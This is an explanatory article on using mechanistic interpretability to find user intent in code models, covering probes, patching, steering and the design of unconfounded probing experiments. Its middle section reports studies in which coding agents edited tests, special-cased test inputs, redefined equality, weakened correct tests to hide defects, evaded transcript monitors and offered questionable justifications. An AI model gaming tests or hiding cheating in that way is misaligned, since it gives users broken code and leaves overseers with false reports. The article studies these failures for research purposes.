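# Finding user intent inside code-generating language models

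## Requests, programs and the inside of a code model

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. A person describes what they want in ordinary words, sometimes with an example or a test, and the model produces source code in a language such as Python or Rust. Its developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the trained model uses to turn a description into a program. Those rules, whatever they are, are stored in millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

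Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model computes by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can start from the parts of a network and ask what each one does, or start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. The search for user intent mostly follows the second approach. Researchers start from the concept of what the person wants the program to do, then ask whether the model represents it in a form they can find and distinguish from the way the program is written.

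### One request, three programs

Suppose a person types "return the largest even number in a list". A model might answer with a Python loop:

```python
def largest_even(numbers):
    best = None
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0 and (best is None or n > best):
            best = n
    return best
```

It might use a comprehension, which is Python's compact notation for building one list out of another:

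```python
def largest_even(numbers):
    return max([n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0])
```

Or it might write Rust, with a chain of iterator methods that hand values along one at a time:

```rust
fn largest_even(numbers: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    numbers.iter().copied().filter(|n| n % 2 == 0).max()
}
```

Given the list 3, 8, 5, 2, all three programs find 8. Given the list 3, 7, which has no even numbers, they behave differently. The loop returns `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The comprehension crashes, because Python treats the maximum of an empty list as an error. The Rust version also returns `None`, but its declared return type forces the caller to handle that case. The person never mentioned lists without even numbers, so the request allows all three behaviours. But the person may well care which one they get, and might not notice the difference until the program crashes.

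Several things that everyday speech runs together come apart here.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | What the person wants the program to do, including requirements left unsaid | The largest even number, and some particular behaviour when there is none |
| Request | The words, examples and tests the person gives the model | "Return the largest even number in a list" |
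| Task | The behaviour asked for: which outputs or effects should follow from which inputs | 3, 8, 5, 2 gives 8 |
| Algorithm | The steps that get from input to output | Go through the list once, keeping the largest even number so far |
| Expression | How the program is written: language, constructs, names, layout | Python or Rust, loop or comprehension, `best` or some other name |

At the top of this ladder, the user intends more than the request states. Further down, the algorithm and the way it is written can vary independently. The Python loop and the Rust chain use the same algorithm, since both pass through the list once and keep a running maximum, but they share almost no code. The comprehension is also in Python but uses a different algorithm, which first builds a complete list of even numbers. If a model's internal state differs between the two Python programs, a researcher cannot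 tell from that alone whether the algorithm or the way it is written is responsible. The design of comparisons therefore matters a great deal in this work.

A specification is a statement of intended behaviour precise enough to check a program against. One specification for this example would require the result to be an even number from the list that no other even number in the list exceeds, or `None` if the list has no even numbers. Somebody had to decide on the last clause, and two people can type the same request and need different specifications, so an experiment that sorts its prompts by task measures something narrower than intent.

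### From tokens to a program

Before a model receives text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The Qwen family of open models uses byte-level byte-pair encoding, as the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes. This method starts from single bytes and merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word tends to become one token and an unusual variable name splits into several. Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model in that family, has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), while the small DeepSeek-Coder model in *Grammar-Based Code Representation* (2025) has one of 32,256. The same line of Python can therefore take up more token positions in one model than in another.

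Nearly all current code models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and then revises that vector layer by layer. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder it has 3,584 numbers, and there are 28 layers. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as a sum:

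new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (28 in the 7-billion model), and each head compares the current token with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current hidden state. A head could carry something about the word "even" from the request to the place where the model is about to write the condition of an `if`. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It expands the hidden state into a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of this longer vector. The 7-billion model has 18,944 of them in each layer, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*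 (2025).

Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth is the initial token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, and researchers can use it to break a computation down into the contributions of separate components.

At the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the program is complete.

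Because attention in these models runs only backwards, a token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The hidden state at the last token of the request can therefore draw on everything the person wrote, but on none of the answer. Once the model has produced `for n in numbers:`, all later hidden states can draw on that line too, so a researcher looking for intent in them may mistake traces of code already written for a plan.

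### Directions, and the trouble with single neurons

Searching for a single neuron that becomes active when a request concerns even numbers usually fails, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic, so the standard components of a model are poor units for explanation.

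Researchers have turned instead to directions, which are lines in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a hidden state is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property in the current input. If so, projecting a hidden state onto the direction for "even" measures how strongly that property is present, and adding more of the direction should shift the model's output to match. Directions also suit the residual stream, where no operation singles out the individual numbers in a hidden state, so a property has no reason to line up with any one of them.

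Superposition is the usual explanation for how a model could hold more properties than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For example, a hidden state of two numbers might store three properties: whether the request concerns even numbers, calendar dates, or file permissions. Each property gets an arrow in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only "even numbers" is present, at strength 1, the hidden state's projection is 1 onto the "even numbers" arrow and −0.5 onto each of the others. A rule that discards negative values recovers the right answer. When "even numbers" and "dates" occur together, the properties interfere, and the projection onto each of their arrows is 0.5 instead of 1.

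The scheme works as long as the properties are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the reason rare properties are the natural candidates for it. A space of 3,584 dimensions has room for far more than 3,584 nearly perpendicular arrows. This arrangement also explains why individual neurons are misleading. In the plane, the vertical coordinate rises for dates and falls for file permissions, so anyone watching only that number would conclude that the network had linked two unrelated subjects.

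Neither the linear hypothesis nor superposition is settled. Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts, and they cite representations that curve or spread over several interacting dimensions. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Rotating a set of perpendicular directions also produces them, and they appear even in networks with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over from toy networks to real ones but were much less sure that the geometry would. In studies of intent, failing to find a direction for a property therefore does not show that the model does not represent it.

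### Four methods and what each can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states, for example whether the request was for an even or odd number. High accuracy on new requests shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property, such as the word "even" itself.

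Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. A researcher could take a hidden state from a run on "largest odd number", put it into a run on "largest even number", and check whether the model now writes a test for odd numbers. A change is causal evidence that this place in the network matters for this behaviour, although a whole hidden state carries the request's wording as well as its task. The absence of a change proves little, since another pathway may supply the same information.

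Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model generates. Researchers often compute the direction by subtracting the average hidden state of examples without a property from the average of examples with it. If the program changes as predicted, the direction has causal influence, but steering may also affect other properties. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

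A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to represent each hidden state with a few active features out of many, and to reconstruct the hidden state from them. It doesn't need a property chosen in advance, so it can find properties nobody thought to look for. A person or another model then names each feature based on the texts that activate it most. These names are guesses, and many of the features may not affect what the model does.

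Researchers can test such a guess by intervening. In one study surveyed in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), Templeton and colleagues held certain code features at fixed values and, in selected examples, got a model to write insecure code or report bugs that did not exist. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend using probes to propose where a property might be, then patching or steering to find out whether it matters there.

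### Why researchers study this in code

A researcher can test a program by running it, whereas deciding whether an essay does what its reader asked for is a matter of judgement. For example, a researcher can run each version of `largest_even` on a thousand lists, compare the outputs with the right answers, and label the program correct or incorrect. The label is only as reliable as the tests. They cover a list with no even numbers, such as 3, 7, only if someone included one and decided what the answer should be.

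Programming languages also come with a grammar, which lists every construct in advance. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) used this list to compile 58 Python and 57 Rust concepts and measured each in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For every concept, he wrote one set of prompts with the construct in its proper role and another with the keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment or string, to separate the `for` of a loop from the word "for". He counted neurons, despite their drawbacks, rather than sparse autoencoder features, because each autoencoder learns its own features and those of two models have no built-in correspondence. The study concerns grammar, which is at the bottom of the ladder. A `for` loop can serve any task, and there is no comparable list of what people might want from a program.

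Code also lets researchers vary meaning and form separately, as the three versions of `largest_even` show. They can keep the task fixed and change the language, constructs or names, or they can change the task with a small edit, such as turning `== 0` into `!= 0`, which gives the largest odd number. Few kinds of writing allow this so freely while also letting a machine check whether the meaning changed. This check covers only the program's behaviour, not the model's internal states. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) notes that the field has no established ground truth for explanations of code models, so a claim about what a hidden state represents has to rest on indirect evidence.

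## Why look for user intent inside a code model

The argument for looking inside a code model starts from the fact that it sometimes writes a worse program than it can, which OpenAI researchers noticed in 2021. The work needs a justification because collecting indirect evidence about hidden states is slow, and most people who get a wrong program will correct it or ask again, with no reason to care which part of the network was responsible.

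### The Codex experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek, Jun et al., 2021) described Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex is long out of date, but the paper's distinction between incompetence and misalignment is still useful. A model that cannot do what the user wants is incompetent. A model is misaligned with the user's intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, despite being able to output A and to tell situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

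A model counts as "capable" of a behaviour here if researchers can bring it out by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, or by altering the network directly. It also counts if it can solve another problem that requires the same ability. Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions and said that no satisfactory formal definition existed.

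The researchers tested Codex on 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises that each come with a description, a reference solution and tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. These programs usually ran without raising an error but gave wrong answers. The researchers placed three solved examples from other problems before each new problem, either all correct or all buggy, and compared the results with those from prompts that had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

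Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and the comment helped only a little. Chen and colleagues give the pass rates only in a graph, so readers have to estimate the gap.

The better results after correct examples show that Codex could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not report doing it. They also considered that buggy examples might be such unusual input that the model loses the ability to write good code, rather than failing to use it. They thought this unlikely because GitHub contains a lot of bad code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a larger test set for a related problem, in which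 the bug is in the function the model has to finish. Its 1,896 cases were made by replacing an operator in a correct solution with its opposite, such as plus with minus, and keeping only the changes that made a test fail.

Not everyone accepted the word "misaligned". Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the experiment captured what people fear about more dangerous systems, that they would know how to do what we want but not be motivated to do it. A commenter objected that Codex had learned to find the most probable continuation, so following bugs with bugs was intended. Shah answered that he cared whether the model solved his problem, not what its developers had trained it for. They did not really disagree about what Codex would write, which suggests that more completions would not have settled the matter. Chen and colleagues asked for transparency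 tools that could show whether a model is aligned when its inputs and outputs are not enough to tell.

### The intent gap

HumanEval comes with tests, but someone typing a request into a coding assistant often has none. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a typical model's program keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. The code looks fine, but a user who wanted to drop every number that appears more than once expected 1, 3, 4. Lahiri argues that the gap matters more now because models write code faster than people can review it and many users accept it unread.

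His proposal, intent formalization, is to translate informal requests automatically into specifications that a machine can check. The simplest specifications are tests, followed by contracts, which are assertions the computer checks as the program runs. Languages such as Dafny go further and let a verifier prove that a property holds for every possible input. The most complete specifications are detailed enough for a compiler to generate the program.

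A first attempt at a contract for `largest_even` might be:

```python
if result is not None:
    assert result in numbers and result % 2 == 0
    assert all(n <= result for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0)
```

A function that always returns `None` passes this check. Lahiri would call the contract sound, because it accepts correct programs, but incomplete, because it also accepts wrong ones. He describes the same mistake in a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had rated that specification strong, although a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The contract above needs another clause that allows `None` only when the list has no even numbers.

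That repair still leaves open whether this particular user wanted `None` or an error. Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so someone eventually has to ask. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. It also measured how well people judged code, not how well the model inferred their intent.

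### When the tests contradict the request

Tests can also pull a model away from what the user asked for. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that no program could pass them and still follow the written specification. The tasks were 103 hard, self-contained problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 from SWE-bench, where an agent has to repair real software spread over many files. The "one-off" version changed a single expected value. The "conflicting" version added a duplicate of an existing test with a different expected output, so the tests also contradicted one another. The main prompts told models to follow the specification, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

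GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that checked for the tests' inputs, or that counted its calls so that it could return a different answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 redefined equality so that a value would equal any string.

Later studies found that the behaviour persists in some newer models. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks on Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated them with notes the model had written in earlier sessions, where it had been right to update tests because they were out of date. The notes more than doubled its cheating rate, though the same procedure barely affected Claude Fable 5. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 short Python tasks, each with four tests that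 agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it.

| Study | Tasks | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting, with an option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5 | 9% |
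| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% |
| Liang and colleagues | SWE-bench, conflicting, with its own notes | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% |
| Ozer and Nti | 20 short tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Ozer and Nti | 20 short tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |

These figures don't show a simple trend in either direction, though Chen and colleagues expected misalignment to get worse as models grew. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in their sample cheated less than an older one. The rates also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt.

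A cheating rate is also an imperfect measure of user intent. Ozer and Nti told the agent to implement the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Someone who writes that might really want the tests to pass. When they added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes. So at least some of what they counted as cheating in their main experiment may have been a reasonable guess about an ambiguous request.

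### Three causes of the same wrong program

Suppose the person now asks for "the largest even number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one", and the model still writes `max([n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0])`, which crashes on `[3, 7]`. There are at least three possible explanations for this mistake.

The model may never have represented the requirement. In that case, the hidden states from which it wrote the code contained no usable information about the last few words of the request, so it wrote a program for the request without those words.

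The model may instead have represented the requirement wrongly. For example, its hidden states might represent the looser condition that the function must not return a number when the input has no even numbers, which a crash would satisfy.

Or the model may have represented the requirement correctly and not used it. Taking `max` of a comprehension is a very common way to write this kind of function, and the model could have followed that pattern even though the information about `None` was available.

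The program and its crash are identical in all three cases, so testing the program cannot distinguish them, but they call for different remedies. If the requirement is missing, the user can state it more prominently, or developers can train the model on requests that end in a condition. If the model has misread the requirement, repeating the same words may produce the same misreading, but an example that separates the two interpretations helps, such as "3, 7 gives `None`, not an error". If the model represents the requirement correctly but doesn't use it, more information may not help. Developers would need to strengthen the connection between the representation and the code, by training or steering, or compare the finished program with what the hidden states contained and flag any differences.

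Real failures have the same ambiguity. Chen and colleagues asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to `y`, subtracts 4 from both `x` and `w`, and returns the product of four numbers. Codex changed `y` and `x`, did not change `w`, and returned `z * w`. It may never have represented the instruction about `w`, may have attached it to the wrong variable, or may have represented it correctly and lost it by the third line.

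The three causes also don't explain every failure. A model can represent a requirement and use it when generating code, but still fail because it has incorrectly learned that `max` returns `None` for an empty list. This is incompetence as Chen and colleagues define it, and the remedy is to teach the model more Python.

A researcher could narrow down the possible explanations by asking the model what `largest_even` should return for 3, 7. If it answers `None`, it can represent the requirement. But the question is a new prompt and produces new hidden states, so the answer doesn't establish what the model represented when it wrote the crashing program. The model's written reasoning, if available, gives more direct evidence. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning 95% of the time, so they had evidently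 not missed the specification, but they clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time. Two explanations remain for the effect of the extra sentence about priority. It may have given the models information they had no way of knowing, or it may have given more weight to a priority they already represented but did not act on.

Zhong and colleagues had the same difficulty. In one of their tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop some database code from using outdated setting names, but an altered test required the code to prefer the outdated name. The model wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether it had made up this excuse or misunderstood the task.

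### Is it worth the cost?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think the diagnosis isn't worth the effort. Anyone can run tests on any model, including those with private weights, while most published work on what code models represent concerns open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. Simple remedies also work fairly well. Giving GPT-5 the option to hand the task to a person cut its cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by five-sixths, and hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. A few well-chosen questions doubled how often developers judged code correctly. If one added sentence fixes the program, the sceptic sees little reason to find out which of the three causes was responsible.

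Interpretability researchers disagree about how useful their work is. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a much more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In December 2025 the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for less emphasis on complete reverse engineering and more on problems where researchers can measure progress, starting with the simplest method that might work. Barez and colleagues warned in 2026 that directions may not carry over to new prompts, so anyone relying on a direction would have to keep checking it.

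The sceptic's remedies have limits, however. GPT-5's 54% rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks was measured with a strict instruction already in the prompt. A looser prompt gave 66%, so the strict instruction helped far less on realistic software than on short problems. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the original tasks, which contain no conflict. Letting the model hand over the task helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped GPT-5.

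Tests also need protection from the agent. Liang and colleagues built 50 cases in which the test was correct and the program was broken, including a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. Agents with notes from earlier, legitimate repairs weakened the correct tests, which then passed and hid the defects. A second model that reads the transcripts is only a partial safeguard. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Ozer and Nti cite earlier work in which models learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning.

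TiCoder decides what to ask the user by generating many programs and comparing them, which Lahiri notes takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. If a researcher could tell from the hidden states that a model was undecided between returning `None` and raising an error, the system could ask the user about that before writing any code. Reading the model's internals would then help it ask clarifying questions rather than replace them.

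The sceptic is right about one large part of user intent, though. If two people give the same model the same request and context, the hidden states at the end of the request are the same for both, up to rounding. If one person wants the code to return `None` and the other wants it to raise an error, but neither says so, no probe can detect the difference. At best, a researcher can find the model's guess about what the user wants, and only the user can say whether that guess is right.

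For the part of the user's intent that the request conveys, reading the model's internals provides evidence that simpler methods lack about why a particular program went wrong. Researchers still need tests and specifications, because training a probe requires labelled examples, and the labels come from somebody's statement of what each request was for. If that statement is wrong, the probe will learn the error.

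## Designing a test that separates the request from its expression

Researchers can't label a hidden state with the user's intent just by inspecting it, so they have to choose a measurable proxy for intent and design their prompts so that a probe can't succeed by detecting something else.

### What researchers measure in place of intent

The simplest stand-in for intent is task identity, meaning which problem a program solves. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) tests, layer by layer, whether hidden states are more alike for solutions to the same problem in two programming languages than for solutions to unrelated problems. The label is fairly objective because a researcher can check it. But it leaves out unstated requirements, such as what `largest_even` should do with 3 and 7, neither of which is even. The comparison also uses finished code, so it concerns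 what programs do rather than what anyone asked for.

Comments, docstrings and names are semantic cues, which suggest what code does but aren't executed by the computer. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In one version the cue and the code agree, in another they changed only the cue, for example from "even" to "odd", and in the third they changed only the code. The behaviour that the cue suggests then serves as the label. However, a comment may be out of date, or its author may not be the person now asking for help. Abdelsalam and colleagues accept that neither the cue nor the code is authoritative without an outside check.

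The labels in Kwon (2026), *They Infer What You Meant*, come closer to capturing an actual wish. In each message, a person shares something they have made and wants either recognition or criticism. The object is the same in both cases, so the label depends on the wish rather than the object. But the wish is about the kind of reply the person gets, not how a program should behave. The senders are also imaginary, so the labels record what Kwon meant each message to convey.

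Other researchers label a request by whether the model's program passes its tests. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for 444 programming problems. This label mixes understanding with ability, because a model can understand a hard problem and still fail its tests. A program can also pass without meeting a requirement that no test covers. Tests in the prompt can also shape the program. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that visible tests moved models' code closer to the reference solution even when the prompt restricted use of the tests.

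Task identity is the easiest of the four to control, and the wish for praise or criticism is the closest to intent, but none covers a user's unstated requirements for a program.

### Representing a task and representing that someone wants it

Even a perfect label for the task would not show which proposition the system represents or what attitude it takes to that proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers describes this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing either of two propositions, "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system could also take different attitudes to either proposition, holding it as a goal, a belief about the world, or a supposition it is reasoning from.

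Similarly, in `largest_even`, a direction for `None` might be active both for "return `None` if there are no even numbers" and for "never return `None`". Even a state that stands for the whole proposition "the function returns `None` when there are no even numbers" could represent what the user wants, what the existing code does, or what a comment wrongly claims. In most experiments, each prompt mentions one task and the user wants that task done, so a probe for "mentioned" and a probe for "wanted" would get identical scores.

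A researcher could separate them with a pair of prompts like this:

- "My colleague needs the largest even number and I need the largest odd number. Write my function."
- "My colleague needs the largest odd number and I need the largest even number. Write my function."

Both prompts in a pair mention both tasks and contain exactly the same words, so a probe that only detects which tasks are present can't tell them apart. A probe could still succeed by picking whichever task comes second, so half the pairs should put the speaker's own need first.

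A researcher running this test is looking for something like a belief about the user's goal, which doesn't require the model to want anything. Chalmers suggests that probing suits belief-like attitudes and doesn't obviously extend to a system's own goals, so the user's goal may be easier to find than the model's own. He also points out that a probe needs ground truth, which is available in artificial settings but much harder to get in realistic ones.

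### Building the prompts

This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the tasks "largest even number" and "largest odd number" differently, independently of the programming language and the wording of the request.

She starts by crossing task with language, so that each task occurs equally often with each language. That gives four combinations: even in Python, even in Rust, odd in Python and odd in Rust. Then she writes eight phrasings of each task, such as these four:

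| Largest even | Largest odd |
|---|---|
| the largest even number | the largest odd number |
| the largest number divisible by two | the largest number not divisible by two |
| the largest number that does not leave a remainder when halved | the largest number that leaves a remainder when halved |
| the largest number ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | the largest number ending in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 |

The word "not" occurs once in each column. If it occurred only in requests for odd numbers, a probe could learn to detect that word instead of the task.

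Two tasks, two languages and eight phrasings make 32 prompts. She writes a version of each for ten kinds of list, such as prices, scores and ages, for a total of 320.

Every prompt ends with the same sentence, "Write the function `pick(numbers)`", and she reads the hidden state at its last token. Two prompts that differ only in the task form a surface-matched pair, because their text differs only before this final sentence. Kwon built his messages the same way. Both messages in a pair end with the same sentence, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now", and only the sentence before it shows whether the sender wants recognition or criticism.

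Matching the endings ensures that the probe isn't responding to the token it reads. But attention may have carried information about earlier words into that position, so the researcher also holds out whole phrasings. She trains the probe on seven phrasings, tests it on the eighth, and repeats this until each has been the test phrasing. A random split of the 320 prompts would be a much weaker test, because "the largest even number" would appear in training with prices and in the test with scores. The probe could then succeed just by recognising wording from its training data.

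### How a probe can score 100% by reading the language

Suppose the researcher doesn't cross task with language, and instead writes "Use Python" in every request for even numbers and "Use Rust" in every request for odd numbers. Task and language are then confounded, meaning they always vary together.

In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 3 for Python and −3 for Rust, and the second is 1 for even and −1 for odd. If all the "even" examples are in Python and all the "odd" ones are in Rust, they sit at (3, 1) and (−3, −1). A simple probe subtracts the "odd" average from the "even" average to get the direction (6, 2), and classifies a request as "even" if its projection on that direction is positive.

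| Request | Hidden state | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, Python | (3, 1) | 20 | even |
| Odd, Rust | (−3, −1) | −20 | odd |
| Even, Rust | (−3, 1) | −16 | odd |
| Odd, Python | (3, −1) | 16 | even |

The probe classifies every request in the confounded set correctly, including held-out phrasings, but misclassifies every request from the two combinations that the researcher left out. It would still have scored 100% on the confounded set if the second number had always been zero, meaning that the model did not represent the task at all.

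With the crossed set, she can train the probe on Python requests alone. The averages are then (3, 1) and (3, −1), and subtracting them cancels the language and gives the direction (0, 2). Rust requests score 2 for even and −2 for odd, so the probe classifies them all correctly without having been trained on any. This would be evidence that the model represents these two tasks in the same way for both languages.

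Real results usually fall in between. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse the same design with shapes and colours. They train a probe to tell squares from circles on red examples and test it on blue ones. In the terms of the example here, their approximation for the error rate on Rust is

error ≈ Φ(−α · d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average "even" and "odd" states in Rust, σ is the spread of the Rust scores along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The important term is α, the cosine of the angle between the even–odd direction in Python and the one in Rust. If d is four times σ, parallel directions (α = 1) give an error of about 2%, directions 60 degrees apart give 16%, and perpendicular ones give 50%, which is guessing.

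The formula applies when the threshold is midway between the two Rust averages. A probe that keeps its Python threshold can fail just because all the Rust scores have shifted to one side of it. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "even" request scores higher than a randomly chosen "odd" one. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing would give 0.5.

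If the probe fails on Rust, the researcher should train another one on Rust itself. If that one also fails, there may be no readable task information in the Rust states. If it succeeds, the information is there but lies along a different direction. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that any property a transformer passes through a linear step must occupy the same subspace in every context. But their theorem assumes that a single linear readout can recover the property in all contexts, so it doesn't establish whether a given task is such a property. They also trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output stage. That stage was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same states was about 20% accurate, so a model can use information that a linear probe misses.

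In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) ran a crossed experiment on real code models, though they measured data types rather than tasks. They generated the same programs in Java, in Python with type annotations and in Python without them, choosing names at random for each version. Their probes predicted the type of a function's result, such as `int` or a list of strings. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model SantaCoder, a probe trained on Java beat a random-label control by 83 percentage points on Java, 70 on annotated Python and 15 on plain Python. With CodeLlama-7B, a Java-trained probe's lead on plain Python was only 4 points. One likely reason is that Java code states the result's type just before the function call, so the probe could learn to detect the written type name. Without the test on plain Python, the probe would have seemed to detect types in general.

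Outside code, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to judge how well language learners write. They used nine collections of essays that differed in language, topic and mix of ability, a confound they couldn't remove when building the data. Average agreement with the human grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.587 on new essays from the same collections and 0.379 on a collection the probe had not seen. A baseline using only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.141 lower than the probes in the first case and 0.043 lower in the second, so most of the probes' advantage depended on having trained on the same collection.

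### Baselines and control tasks

A bag-of-words classifier predicts the label from the words in a prompt, ignoring their order. If it does as well as the probe on held-out phrasings, the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. Kwon's bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48 on his held-out phrasings, about the same as guessing. He also built a deliberately flawed version of the test, with distinctive wording for each class and no held-out phrasings. In that version, the probe scored 100% at every layer he tested, including an early one. With the proper design, its accuracy was 74% at that early layer and rose with depth. A perfect score at an early layer therefore suggests that the probe may be relying on wording.

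Word counts are an easy baseline to beat, and eight phrasings by one author may share unnoticed habits. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers at separating unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. On the benchmark that supplied the training data, the probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best text classifier. On requests written by other people using another method, the probes had an AUC of 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640. Researchers can also plant misleading words, as *Structured but Silent* (2026) does with 220 queries. Its probes for what a query requires beat bag-of-words by 12 to 23 percentage points.

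Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can score by chance. The researcher assigns the labels at random, trains and tests the probe as before, and repeats this several times. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, accuracy can differ noticeably from 50%. In Kwon's experiment, which had 120 messages, the best of ten shuffles reached 61% at one layer, so 60% with the real labels at that layer would not have been evidence that the probe had found anything.

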